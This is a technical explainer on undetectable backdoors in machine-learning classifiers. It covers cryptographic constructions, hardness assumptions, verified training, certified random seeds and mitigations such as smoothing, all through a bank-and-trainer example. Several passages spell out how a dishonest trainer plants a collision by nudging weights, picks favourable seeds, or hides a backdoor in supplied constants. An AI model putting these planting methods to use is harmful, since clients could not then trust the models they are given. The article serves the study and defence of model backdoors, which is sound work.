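In experiments on single-layer networks with 100 inputs, the planted collisions were about 200 to 400 million times closer than the best ones that three search methods found without the key. However, the trainer had made these collisions closer than the statistical guarantee allows, so an inspector with unlimited time could tell something was wrong. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient inspectors still couldn't, but they haven't proved it. There is also a limit to how close a trainer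 can make the collisions, since in small networks a standard lattice algorithm recovered the planted collision once it was too close.

Bogdanov and colleagues report that the 2022 backdoor for cosine networks has strength less than 1, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, so an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. For this construction, at least, that conflicts with the 2022 paper's claim that the key gives its holder a power that others lack.

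This shouldn't reassure the bank. If an outsider's method works on backdoored cosine networks, it must work about equally well on honest ones, because otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. Anyone could then manipulate these networks, whoever trained them. Such a method would also weaken the case against certified robustness for this type of network, because an honest network that outsiders can fool so easily isn't robust.

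### A backdoor may be only a piece of knowledge

The 2026 theorem implies that a network may contain nothing that settles whether it has a backdoor. Every network that meets the three conditions, even one trained honestly, very probably contains extremely close collisions. Nobody can find them efficiently by looking at the weights, but a dishonest trainer knows one because they chose it together with the matrix.

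Two clients could therefore receive exactly the same weights, one from a trainer who knows a collision and one from a trainer who doesn't. An inspector would find no difference between the two files, because the collision is a secret stored on the first trainer's computer and not in the weights.

Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a benign use for such a secret. A trainer could reveal a collision to prove that it had trained the network, since nobody else could have found one. The client might welcome this backdoor, but would still have to trust the trainer not to use it for anything else.

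### Some backdoors are undetectable, but not all

According to each of these theorems, a certain type of model can carry a backdoor that a certain type of inspector will miss. The theorems do not imply that every backdoor is hard to find. A careless trainer may leave obvious traces, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by altering the training data will usually not meet their definition of undetectable, since spectral methods often find them.

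Detection software is therefore worth running, but a clean result cannot rule out a backdoor. Suppose 1% of the models on the market have a backdoor, a fifth of those backdoors are undetectable, and a scanner catches all the others while wrongly flagging 5% of honest models. When a model passes the scan, the probability that it has a backdoor falls from 1% to about 0.2%, and a better scanner could barely reduce it further. If scanning became routine, dishonest trainers would have a reason to switch to undetectable backdoors, which would make a clean result weaker evidence that a model has no backdoor.

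Inspection can rule out a backdoor in a simple model. If the bank ordered a rule of the form "approve if income is at least $t$" and received one, it can read the threshold and see that the rule contains nothing else. A decision tree with twenty branches is almost as easy to check. Inspection becomes unreliable when a model is too complicated for anyone to work out what it does on every input.

Many practical models fall between these simple rules and the networks in the white-box theorems. Ordinary training changes every layer, while the theorems for random features and for deep networks need a random layer that stays fixed. Two further results come closer to practice. In 2024, Kalavasis and co-authors extended white-box undetectability to a wider class of neural networks and to language models by using obfuscation, which scrambles a program to hide how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues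 note that even the honest models must then contain scrambled circuits, and that the method is far from practical. For image classifiers that are already trained, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves that efficient inspectors can't reliably distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. "Clean" here means an honest model with random noise added to its weights and its answers unchanged, rather than a model fresh from ordinary training.

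None of these white-box results covers a standard network that is trained in the standard way and compared with other such networks. This gap doesn't show that such networks are safe. The black-box theorem applies to them too, and a client would need evidence that a detector catches every backdoor. Nobody has that evidence for large networks.

### Where the assumptions stand in late 2026

The theorems depend on different assumptions and would fail in different ways.

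| Backdoor | Hidden from | What the proof assumes | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| In any model (2022) | Clients who can only query the model | One-way functions exist | Clients might find triggered inputs |
| In cosine networks (2022) | Efficient inspectors who have the weights | Worst-case lattice problems are hard | A detector might exist |
| In ReLU networks (2022) | Efficient inspectors who have the weights | The planted clique problem is hard | A detector might exist |
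| In deep networks with a fixed random layer (2026) | All inspectors, apart from a small advantage | For hiding, nothing; for the key's value, hard lattice problems | The backdoor stays hidden, but outsiders might find collisions too |

The last row is bad news for clients. A breakthrough on lattices might let the bank detect backdoors in cosine networks, but it wouldn't help the bank tell honest deep networks from backdoored ones. It might instead let everyone do what only the key holder can do now.

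The existence of one-way functions is the safest of these assumptions, because nearly all of modern cryptography depends on it. The planted clique assumption has less support. An inspector can solve the problem by examining all groups of a size proportional to $\log n$, which takes more than polynomial time but much less than exponential time. Nobody has shown that planted clique is hard if some worst-case problem is hard, whereas the lattice assumption gives the cosine networks a guarantee of this kind.

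In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed lattice-based signature scheme. One of its AI models had helped find the attack. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the attack roughly halves the scheme's bits of security but still takes exponential time. HAWK depends on the difficulty of recognising when two lattices are the same apart from a rotation. The attack doesn't carry over to Falcon, a related scheme that rests on a different problem. The backdoor theorems also rest on a different problem from HAWK's, which is finding short vectors in a lattice.

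A quantum algorithm by Simon for the dihedral coset problem drew attention in August. A fast solution to that problem would threaten lattice cryptography. The cryptographer Bernstein (2026) pointed to a computer-checked proof by Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry that the amount of computation the algorithm needs, divided by its chance of success, is at least $2^{n/9}$. At $n$ = 900, that is about $10^{30}$, so this algorithm does not give a fast attack.

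AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* describes an attack from the same month that, by preliminary estimates, needs less computation than the security thresholds set by NIST, the US standards agency. The article also raises the possibility that all public-key encryption, which lets strangers agree on a secret in public, will eventually fail. If that happened, one-way functions could still survive, and digital signatures and the black-box backdoors would survive with them. But the lattice assumption would have to be false, because it implies that secure public-key encryption exists.

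An attack that takes less computation at one key size does not refute the assumption behind the theorem, since that would take a polynomial-time algorithm. The attack still matters to a client with a particular network, because it raises the size at which a backdoor becomes hard to find.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The most prominent hardness assumption disproved in 2026 was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis was that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3SAT with $n$ variables needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case.

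On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published a faster algorithm that its AI had found. The proof comes with a version checked in Lean, a system for verifying mathematics by computer. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the checked version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the written paper, but still refutes the exponential time hypothesis. Anthropic announced a nearly identical result within hours. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that both companies' models had found their proofs on 16 October.

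This doesn't by itself give the bank a polynomial-time detector. The backdoor theorems never assumed the hypothesis. They assume that certain problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, and the new algorithm for 3SAT isn't polynomial either. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) gives its running time as roughly

$$\exp\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right).$$

For a million variables, this number has about 117,000 digits, whereas $n^3$ has 19. Nobody knows whether 3SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm, which is the P versus NP question. If such an algorithm exists, one-way functions don't exist, and the lattice and planted clique assumptions also fail.

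The bank could still try the new algorithm by writing a 3SAT formula that is satisfiable exactly when some key produces a trigger in Snoogle's model. But the formula would need variables for the intermediate steps of the model's computation as well as for the key. If the key had 256 bits and the formula had a million variables, the new algorithm would need far more steps than the about $10^{77}$ attempts needed to try every key.

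## How an accurate, correctly trained model can still hide a backdoor

PAC verification and undetectable backdoors can look contradictory. A bank can get proof that Snoogle's classifier is nearly the best of its kind, yet Snoogle may be able to make that classifier approve anyone who pays, without the bank ever noticing. Both can be true of the same classifier:

1. The client's guarantee in the 2020 definition by Goldwasser and colleagues is $L_D(h) \leq L_D(H) + \varepsilon$. It concerns the average loss on $D$ and nothing else.
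2. Inputs that contain the trigger have almost no probability under $D$. If a backdoored classifier $\tilde h$ differs from a clean one $h$ only on inputs of total probability $p$, their losses differ by at most $p$.
3. So if $h$ meets the bound with room to spare, $\tilde h$ meets it too.
4. A client who accepts $\tilde h$ has accepted a model that really is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, which violates neither completeness nor soundness.

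Suppose the best rule has a loss of 0.12 and the bank sets $\varepsilon = 0.05$, so the limit is 0.17. If the clean classifier has a loss of 0.14 and the trigger has probability one in a billion, the backdoored classifier has a loss of at most 0.140000001.

Triggered inputs are rare, but Snoogle can produce one from any application with a small edit. Similarly, only one whole number in a thousand is a multiple of 1,000, but every whole number is within 500 of one. The simplest backdoor in the 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues works in a similar way. It divides the numbers in a long input into, say, 30 groups. The key is one secret bit per group, which specifies whether the count of non-negative numbers in that group must be odd or even. An input is triggered if every group matches the key. For a randomly chosen key, an ordinary input does this with probability $2^{-30}$, about one in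 a billion. Someone with the key can trigger any input by changing the sign of at most one number per group, and the sign of one further number sets the answer.

The backdoored cosine networks have no such separate rule for rare inputs. For these networks, undetectability replaces step 2 because it already rules out a noticeable difference in loss.

The bound applies to the distribution the bank sampled, but Snoogle's service changes that distribution. Suppose 2% of later applicants buy the edit and 90% of those buyers would default. The classifier approves all the buyers, so its loss on the new mix of applicants is $0.98 \times 0.14 + 0.02 \times 0.9$, or about 0.155. The bank could easily blame this increase on the economy.

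### A client who has only the model and its own samples

If a backdoor is undetectable, no efficient test gives noticeably different results on backdoored and clean models. This includes any efficient procedure for deciding whether to accept a model using only the model and the client's own samples. A client using such a procedure therefore accepts backdoored and clean models almost equally often.

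Adding a proof of near-optimality doesn't change this. In the protocol for thresholds, the certificate depends on the applicants, not on how Snoogle chose the random numbers for training, and an honest trainer can produce it efficiently. Producing and checking the certificate therefore amount to one efficient test of the model. If the client accepts 95% of clean models with honest certificates, it also accepts 95% of backdoored models with honest certificates, up to a negligible difference, so Snoogle doesn't have to cheat in the proof.

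The client can measure the loss just by running the model on sample inputs. The black-box theorem shows that a backdoor can stay hidden from a client who does nothing else with the model, whatever the training method.

For the deep networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, the rates at which a client accepts clean and backdoored networks can differ by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of the two kinds of network. If that distance is 0.1, a client who accepts 95% of clean networks accepts at least 85% of backdoored ones.

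Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must accept the risk of a backdoor. This holds for a client who sees only the model, but a client who can check the training run may be able to reduce that risk.

### What the training run can reveal

The definition of undetectability compares only finished models, not records of how they were produced, so two models can be indistinguishable even when their records are easy to tell apart. Similarly, the output of a good pseudorandom generator looks random to every efficient inspector, but anyone who also has the seed can rerun the generator and confirm that it produced those bits.

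Such records help against the signature-based backdoor. Snoogle plants this backdoor by adding a signature checker to a finished classifier, and no step of the agreed training program does that. If Snoogle has to prove that the agreed program produced exactly the delivered weights, it can't add the checker.

Experiments also suggest that examining the training run can reveal more than examining the weights. Jia and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, a detector that searches a finished model for the smallest change that pushes inputs into each class and raises an alarm if one class needs an unusually small change. A malicious trainer could evade it by lowering the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) when training on backdoored data. Comparing the work of several cloud companies exposed nearly all of the malicious ones. However, these attacks lacked the cryptographic protection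 of the 2022 constructions.

### When only the random numbers are false

Even a complete check of the training run does not detect the white-box backdoors of 2022 if Snoogle supplies the random numbers, because Snoogle carries out the rest of the training correctly.

Rounding aside, the data and the random numbers determine everything else in the run, including every intermediate weight and log entry. So an efficient audit of the run amounts to an efficient test of the random numbers, and Snoogle's numbers pass all such tests if the hardness assumption holds. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, the backdoor stays undetectable even if Snoogle reveals all the random numbers it used. The bank could repeat the whole training with them and find every step correct.

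Methods for checking a training run usually take its starting point as given. Tan and colleagues describe existing proofs of training as starting from the training data and a random seed. The audit by Liu and Sharma starts from initial weights that the client already holds. In the method of Jia and colleagues, the client chooses the initial weights. If the main cloud company chose them instead, it could plant a backdoor in them, and the other companies would start from the same weights and honestly confirm its work.

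The 2026 construction shows how little Snoogle has to change. To plant a collision in a network with 10,000 input numbers, Snoogle can proceed as follows:

1. It picks a secret pattern $z$ of 10,000 plus and minus ones.
2. It draws a row of the first layer honestly, multiplies each entry by the matching entry of $z$ and adds up the results. The total is typically around 100 or −100.
3. It cancels almost all of this total by moving every entry of the row up or down by about 0.01, depending on the sign in $z$. The entries themselves are typically around 1 in size.
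4. It does the same for every other row.

Adding $z$ to any input now leaves the layer's output almost unchanged. But Snoogle has to pick $z$ before fixing the matrix. If somebody else draws the matrix, Snoogle faces the same hard search for a collision as everyone else.

### Certifying the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies: the client supplies the random numbers, the trainer proves that it drew them properly, or a group of servers generates them jointly. Each is needed in addition to verified execution, and they warn that the trainer must then do considerably more work than training alone requires.

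#### The client supplies them

The bank can send Snoogle a random 256-bit seed, which a public generator expands into the starting weights, the order of the examples and any other random numbers the program needs. This takes the bank almost no work, but it requires a stronger assumption than ordinary pseudorandomness. A pseudorandom generator's output is only guaranteed to look random to people who don't know the seed, and Snoogle needs the seed to do the training. The usual solution is to assume that the generator behaves like a perfectly random function.

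Before it learns the seed, Snoogle must also commit to everything it is free to choose. Otherwise it could adapt those choices to the random numbers.

The bank must also compare the starting weights exactly. If it allowed differences of a few hundredths, Snoogle could take the certified matrix, move the entries by about 0.01 as in step 3, and plant a collision. Later in the run, the bank may have to allow some differences. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that two models trained with the same seed and data order can end up with different weights on different types of graphics processor.

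#### The trainer proves that it drew them properly

Snoogle has to show that the numbers came from a source it couldn't control, because planted numbers would pass any efficient test of the numbers themselves. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) uses a public source of timestamped random bits to set the order of the training data. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) derives the seed from the latest block of a blockchain, a shared public ledger, so nobody can predict it. The bank then has to trust that Snoogle can't influence the source.

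*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) avoids the need for an outside source for the seed by hashing the whole dataset together with a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses. This number lets an honest trainer repeat an experiment with a different seed, but it also gives Snoogle about 4.3 billion seeds to pick from. If a random seed suits Snoogle with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $K$ seeds does is at most $Kp$.

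Trying 4.3 billion seeds isn't enough to plant a strong collision. In a network with 10,000 inputs and 100 rows, the chance that a random matrix brings all 100 totals for a given $z$ below a tenth of their typical size is about $10^{-110}$. But Snoogle could control smaller details, such as which records come last. In a set of 100,000 loan records, two particular records come last with probability 1 in 5 billion, so 4.3 billion seeds give Snoogle a better than even chance of finding an order that ends with them. If Snoogle also supplies the data, it can change one character in one record and get another 4.3 billion seeds to try.

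Choi and colleagues estimate that their new checks require about 1.3% as much computation as the training. The auditor has to see the data, weights and code, and the scheme assumes the hash function is perfectly random. The researchers acknowledge that their protocol can't yet detect inserted backdoors, because it can miss small additions of data and small changes to the weights. A certified seed helps against backdoors only if the check of the remaining steps is strict enough.

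#### Several parties generate them jointly

Manuel Blum introduced the idea of a coin-flipping protocol in 1981. Each party picks a random string of bits and commits to it. Once everyone has committed, they reveal their strings and add them position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0. If the bank picked 0110 and Snoogle picked 1011, the result is 1101. The result is random as long as one party is honest, because the others had to commit before they saw that party's string.

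The last party to reveal its string learns the result before anyone else and may refuse to continue if it dislikes the result. The others can exclude it and start again with new strings, so five dishonest parties can force at most five extra draws. The protocol takes only a few messages.

If the bank takes part, it doesn't have to trust the others. Outsiders may still want others to take part, because a bank that chose all the random numbers alone could plant a backdoor itself. A regulator might insist on contributing a string if it suspects the bank.

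#### What certification achieves

If the random numbers are certified, the bank supplied the program and the data, and Snoogle has proved every step, then Snoogle has no secret about the model that the bank couldn't also have. The model may still make mistakes that somebody can exploit, and a deep network of the 2026 type still contains collisions, but Snoogle has no advantage in finding them.

For some simple models, it hardly matters where the random numbers come from. If the function that training minimises has a single lowest point, every successful run ends near the same weights. The proof by Tan and colleagues that a model is close to this optimum then limits how much planted randomness can change the weights. This doesn't protect random-feature networks, because training never adjusts their hidden layer.

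### Buying computing power or buying expertise

All three remedies fit a bank that has its own program and data and only rents Snoogle's machines. They do not solve the problem if Snoogle also supplies the data or designs the program.

Random starting weights have a known distribution, such as the normal distribution, so a certified source can provide them. No source can provide loan records this way, because the bank doesn't know their distribution. A proof of execution would still pass if Snoogle had relabelled records to teach the classifier a trigger.

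Kaneko shows that a defender can reconstruct a trigger planted only through labels. Planting such a trigger means teaching the model a rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many examples can use the same method to learn the rule. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights and found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but was impossible for the defender to reconstruct. When the rule was cryptographically hard to learn, the attack failed.

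This result is of limited help to the bank. The bank would need examples of triggered applications, which it might get only after discovering the fraud. The result also concerns reconstructing a backdoor's rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and it doesn't cover a supplier who designs the training inputs themselves around a secret key.

A client who buys Snoogle's expertise as well as its computing faces a further risk. Suppose Snoogle writes the training program and includes a large table of fixed numbers for the first layer, which it says its engineers found to work well. If Snoogle planted a collision in that table, certifying random draws would not prevent it, because the table's numbers are not drawn during training. Snoogle can run the program faithfully, use certified random numbers for everything else and still keep its backdoor key.

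Cryptographers have met this problem before. The US standards agency NIST once recommended Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator that contained fixed constants of unexplained origin. Someone who chose these constants in a particular way could predict the generator's output.

The bank could refuse any program with unexplained constants, but much of what an expert sells contains them. The weights of a pre-trained model are an enormous table of such numbers. Jia and colleagues justify letting the client choose the initial weights by noting that clients commonly start from a pre-trained model. But a client who chooses pre-trained weights still has to trust whoever trained them.

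PAC verification needs no agreed program, so it still works when the bank buys expertise. But it only bounds the loss, so it can't replace the missing protection against backdoors. For the loan classifier, the checks compare as follows:

| Check | Is it nearly the best of its kind? | Did Snoogle run the agreed training? | Does it exclude a trigger that only Snoogle knows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on fresh applications | Measures the loss, but not the best possible loss | No | No |
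| PAC verification | Yes, for classes that have a protocol | No | No |
| Inspection of the weights | No | No | Only in simple models |
| Proof of every step, with Snoogle's random numbers | No | Yes, except for the random numbers | No, but it excludes triggers that require a departure from the program |
| Proof of every step, with certified random numbers and the bank's program and data | No | Yes | Yes, under the assumptions above |
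| Proof of every step, with certified random numbers but Snoogle's program or data | No | Yes | No |

A bank without its own expertise could try to buy the training program and the computation separately. It could pay one company to write a program with no unexplained constants, have others review it, and then hire Snoogle to run it on the bank's data with certified random numbers. The bank would need enough data of its own, and it could not use pre-trained weights unless somebody could prove how they had been trained.

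## Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

A bank that can't tell whether Snoogle's classifier has a backdoor may still be able to use it safely, as long as it doesn't accept the classifier's answer on each application directly. It can run the classifier on other inputs and combine the answers, or use the classifier only as a guide for building a new model. When these methods work, they work whether or not the classifier has a backdoor, so the bank doesn't need to detect one.

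### Averaging over noisy copies

Suppose Snoogle's trigger is a particular pair of final digits in the requested amount. The bank can make several hundred copies of each application, add a different random sum of up to a few hundred dollars to the amount in each copy, and average the classifier's answers. Only about one copy in 100 still has the trigger digits, and changing the amount by a few hundred dollars rarely affects whether a loan is good.

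This method is called randomised smoothing, and researchers developed it against adversarial examples. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues analyses it as a defence against backdoors. Let the model $h$ give each input a score between −1 (refuse) and +1 (approve). The client adds independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in the input and averages the resulting scores. For any two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the averaged score $\tilde h$ satisfies

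$$|\tilde h(x) - \tilde h(x')| \leq \frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x - x'\|,$$

where $e\sqrt2$ is about 3.84 and $\|x-x'\|$ is the straight-line distance. If the two inputs are much closer together than $\sigma$, their clouds of noisy copies overlap almost completely, so the client averages over nearly the same points. The bound assumes nothing about $h$ and therefore holds for a maliciously designed model too.

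With $\sigma = 0.25$, a trigger that moves the input by 0.01 changes the averaged score by at most 0.154. About 740 copies are enough to estimate the averaged score to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, so an application with a true average of −0.3 before the trigger is added would very probably still be refused afterwards.

The noise also blurs real differences between inputs. If the true score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and inputs are uniform over some region, averaging adds at most $2L\sigma\sqrt n$ to the average error, where $n$ is the number of input numbers. This bound can be very loose. With 10,000 input numbers between 0 and 1 and $\sigma = 0.25$, it is below 0.05 only if the true score varies by at most 0.1 over all possible inputs. But the client can measure the averaged model's loss on fresh data instead of relying on the bound. Goldwasser and colleagues cite experiments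 by Jeremy Cohen and co-authors in which smoothed networks stayed accurate.

The protection depends on the trigger's size being bounded. If Snoogle knows $\sigma$, it can use a trigger that moves the input much further, and an error-correcting code can let the signature-based backdoor survive noise that is small compared with the trigger. Adding enough noise to disable a large trigger may also make the classifier useless on ordinary applications.

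Goldwasser and colleagues object in their 2024 paper on defences that a trainer can also corrupt a whole neighbourhood of inputs. Averaging gives nearby inputs similar answers, but those answers can all be wrong. If a fraud detector passes every tax return that resembles a certain evader's, the average passes them too. In many dimensions, this barely affects accuracy. If inputs are uniform over a ball in 100 dimensions, the inner ball with half the radius contains only about one in $10^{30}$ of them, so a trainer could corrupt all of it.

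Further training is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 how to rewrite any network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged. *BadReasoner* (2025) describes a backdoor in reasoning models that survived fine-tuning on clean examples.

### What secure mitigation means

Many different models can have low loss on the same population. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) treat a backdoor as any malicious choice among them, which covers secret whitelists as well as triggers. The defence replaces the trainer's choice with a standard one.

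*GPM* (2025) proposes a simple version of this for a different problem. A server adds random noise to its statistics to protect people's privacy, but someone may have rigged the noise so that anyone who knows a secret direction can recover what it was meant to hide. The server can keep each noise vector's length and replace its direction with a new random one. This makes the secret direction useless and leaves noise that wasn't rigged as random as before.

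For models, a mitigator $M$ is an efficient procedure that can query the suspect model $f$ and may draw samples from the population $D$. It is secure for a family of populations if each $D$ in the family has a distribution of clean models $G_D$ such that, for every $f$ with loss at most $\varepsilon_0$,

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(M(f),\, G_D\big) \leq \text{a negligible amount},$$

and the new model has loss at most $\varepsilon_1$, except with negligible probability. TV is the total variation distance. $G_D$ may depend on the population but not on $f$. A backdoored model and a clean one therefore lead to essentially the same result, and the trainer's choice no longer matters. Or Zamir has compared this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there were none.

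The definition requires that $f$ be accurate enough and that $D$ belong to the family. The client can check the first condition on fresh examples but usually has to assume the second. That assumption is about $D$, and the client never has to assume that the trainer is honest.

A global mitigator produces a whole new model, while a local one produces only the answer for one input at a time, which can take much less work. When the answers are numbers, the paper also uses a weaker form of security that only requires the answer to be within a margin $\delta$ of the clean model's.

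### Correcting one answer at a time

Suppose the bank also buys a model that predicts the right interest rate for a loan, and that the true rate is very nearly a linear function of $n$ numbers about the applicant. The bank wants the rate for an application $x^*$, which may contain a trigger. It can get the answer without ever running the model on $x^*$:

1. It draws an ordinary input $x$ at random.
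2. It draws a line from $x^*$ through $x$ to the edge of the set of possible inputs, and picks another point $x'$ on that line.
3. It asks the model for the rates at $x$ and $x'$.
4. It extends the straight line through those two answers back to $x^*$.

If $x$ is 0.9 away from $x^*$ and has a rate of 6.8%, and $x'$ is 0.6 away and has a rate of 6.2%, the rate falls by 0.6 points over a distance of 0.3. Over the remaining 0.6 it falls by another 1.2 points, so the rate at $x^*$ is 5%. The bank never queries the model at $x^*$, where it may return 1%.

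With distances $r$ and $r'$, the estimate is

$$\frac{r\,f(x') - r'f(x)}{r - r'}.$$

If both answers are off by at most $\eta$, the estimate is off by at most $\eta\,(r+r')/|r-r'|$. In the example this is $5\eta$, so errors of 0.01 points can grow to 0.05.

The choice of $x'$ needs care, because the model is known to be accurate only on ordinary inputs. An older method by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld adds the answers for a random input $u$ and for $x^* - u$. That works in some number systems, but here $x^* - u$ may fall outside the set of possible inputs or in a region the trainer has corrupted.

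Picking a uniformly random point on the line doesn't work either. Suppose the inputs fill a ball in 10 dimensions and $x^*$ is its centre. Half of the points picked this way would lie in an inner ball of half the radius, which contains only one in 1,024 ordinary inputs. A trainer could corrupt the model's outputs there with little effect on accuracy and spoil about half the estimates.

Goldwasser and colleagues instead set the distance to $r' = t\,u^{1/n}$, where $t$ is the length of the whole line and $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. They prove that $x'$ then has exactly the same distribution as an ordinary input, wherever $x^*$ lies. If the model is badly wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs, at most 2% of the pairs contain a bad answer. The client draws many pairs, discards those whose points are too close together, and takes the median of the remaining estimates, because a minority of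 bad estimates can't move the median far.

In many dimensions the two points tend to be close together and far from $x^*$. With $n = 100$, half of all distances lie between 98.6% and 99.7% of the line's length. Extending a line through points at those two distances multiplies the errors by about 180. The theorem therefore requires a very accurate model:

- On at least 99% of inputs, both the model and some linear rule must be within $\delta/(20n)$ of the true label.
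- For every $x^*$, the corrected answer is then within $\delta$ of the linear rule, except with probability at most $4e^{-s}$.

The procedure takes at most $640s$ queries, regardless of $n$, where $s$ is a security parameter that the client chooses. With $s = 10$, it takes at most 6,400 queries and fails with a probability of about one in 5,500. But to predict an interest rate from 10 numbers to within one percentage point, the model has to be accurate to within 0.005 points on nearly all inputs. The true rates must also follow a linear rule just as closely, which few real quantities do.

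The trainer can still control the answer within the margin $\delta$. If the bank refuses everyone whose predicted rate is above 9%, Snoogle may be able to get applicants just above that limit approved.

An improved version removes this systematic influence if the labels contain only small, symmetric random noise. The client compares the model's answers with true labels on random examples, estimates how far the trainer has shifted the results, and subtracts that shift. The corrected answers are right on average for every input, and the error grows more slowly than $n$. The improvement is mostly theoretical, because with the constants in the proof, the bound on the failure probability at the stated precision falls below 5% only with about $10^{31}$ examples.

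### From straight lines to curves

The same approach works when the true labels follow a polynomial of degree $k$. The client queries $k+1$ points on a line through $x^*$, fits a curve of degree $k$ to the answers and reads off its value at $x^*$. But the errors grow much faster. The theorem requires the model to be more precise than the corrected answer by a factor of

$$4\,(80nk^2)^k.$$

For 10 inputs and degree 2, this is about 41 million.

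Better constants may be possible, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that rapid growth is unavoidable for a client who wants the true polynomial's value at $x^*$. For example, in a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, the polynomial $(1-\|x\|^2)^2$ equals 1 at the centre but is below 0.01 on 99.5% of the ball. A model that always answers 0 is therefore within 0.01 of both this polynomial and the zero polynomial on almost all inputs, so a client who receives that model can't tell whether the true value at the centre is 0 or 1.

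### Rebuilding the whole model

The global mitigator works on yes-or-no features and uses Fourier coefficients, as in the molecule example. A function is $\tau$-heavy if each of its coefficients is zero or at least $\tau$ in size. The toxicity rule in that example has four non-zero coefficients, all of size 1/2, so it is 1/2-heavy, even if the molecules have a hundred other features.

The client first runs the Goldreich–Levin search on the suspect model to find its large coefficients. It then stops using that model and applies the method of Kushilevitz and Mansour to build a new one from those coefficients and its own labelled examples.

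A backdoor can't affect the list. If the model and some $\tau$-heavy function both have an average squared error of at most $(\tau/6)^2$, their coefficients differ by at most $\tau/3$. In the example, the four real coefficients are at least 1/3 in the suspect model, and the others are at most 1/6. A search with a cut-off between these values finds exactly those four in every sufficiently accurate model, whoever trained it. After that, only the client's own data affect the result.

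This argument works only if the coefficients are heavy. If a true coefficient were close to the cut-off, the trainer could slightly change the model to put that coefficient on the list or keep it off, and so have some influence on the new model.

As in mitigation, the trainer in the interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol for proving accuracy helps only with the search. The trainer's weights never enter the final model, so a backdoor planted in them can't survive. But this protocol works in the agnostic setting, where coefficients can be borderline. It guarantees a loss close to the best, though a dishonest trainer may still influence which borderline coefficients the client includes. Mitigation removes that influence by assuming more about the true labels.

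### Why the true labels must follow a pattern

No mitigator can save much work for every possible population. If the labels follow no pattern, a model's outputs on other inputs give no information about the label of $x^*$, and its output at $x^*$ may be corrupted.

Goldwasser and colleagues make this precise for labels chosen by independent coin flips. A mitigator that uses $k$ labelled examples and $q$ queries to the model can do no better than store the labels it has seen and guess the rest. A client without a model can do as well with about $2(k+q)$ labelled examples of its own, as long as $k$ and $q$ are small compared with the number of possible inputs.

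A 2009 result by Vitaly Feldman covers classes that do have a pattern. If a procedure can learn a class from queries under every distribution of inputs, a client with no model can collect a sample large enough to represent the population, treat it as the whole population, and answer all the queries from it. A mitigator that works under every distribution therefore can't be much faster than learning from random examples.

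The mitigators avoid this obstacle by assuming that inputs are uniform over a known set. A finite sample is far from uniform over that set, so the client can't use it to answer the queries.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

A client may also be able to recognise a trigger when it sees one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

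1. The attacker picks a population $D$ and a clean model $f$ from some class.
2. Chance picks an ordinary input $x^*$ from $D$ as the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored model $f^*$ from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on $x^*$ and differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

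The defender can read the whole model. Winning this game doesn't contradict the undetectability results, because here the defender also has a particular input to judge.

Defence can be impossible even for very simple classes unless the trigger $x^*$ is random and the attacker fixes the clean model before seeing the trigger. Suppose every model in the class refuses exactly one input. An attacker who knew $x^*$ in advance could choose a clean model that refuses $x^*$ and a backdoored one that refuses some other random input. The defender would see a model that refuses one random input, together with an input that the model accepts, which is almost always what the defender would see with a clean model too.

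With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is $1 - \Theta(d\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the VC dimension and $\Theta$ hides a constant factor, though guessing wins half the time. The defender repeatedly draws small samples, labels them with the suspect model and uses each sample to predict the label of the given input. If most predictions differ from the model's answer, the defender flags the input. The samples must be small enough that most contain none of the altered inputs, but large enough to predict well.

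For the loan rules with 200 district thresholds and $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, each sample can have about 200,000 applications. With 1,400 samples, or 280 million applications in total, the defender wins at least 99.6% of the time. Nobody has to know whether those loans were repaid. If the attacker may change one decision in 200, the defence can fail completely. Suppose each district has one type of applicant and all types are equally common. Moving a single threshold then changes the decision for only one of the 200 types, and the resulting rule looks as normal as any other.

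A client can efficiently defend any class of functions that it can efficiently learn. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for general polynomial-size circuits, assuming that one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist. The attacker obfuscates a circuit with one special case built in, and the defender can't tell that the input it is given is that special case.

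For decision trees on uniformly random yes-or-no inputs, a defence can be much faster than learning. The defender counts how many questions the tree asks before it answers:

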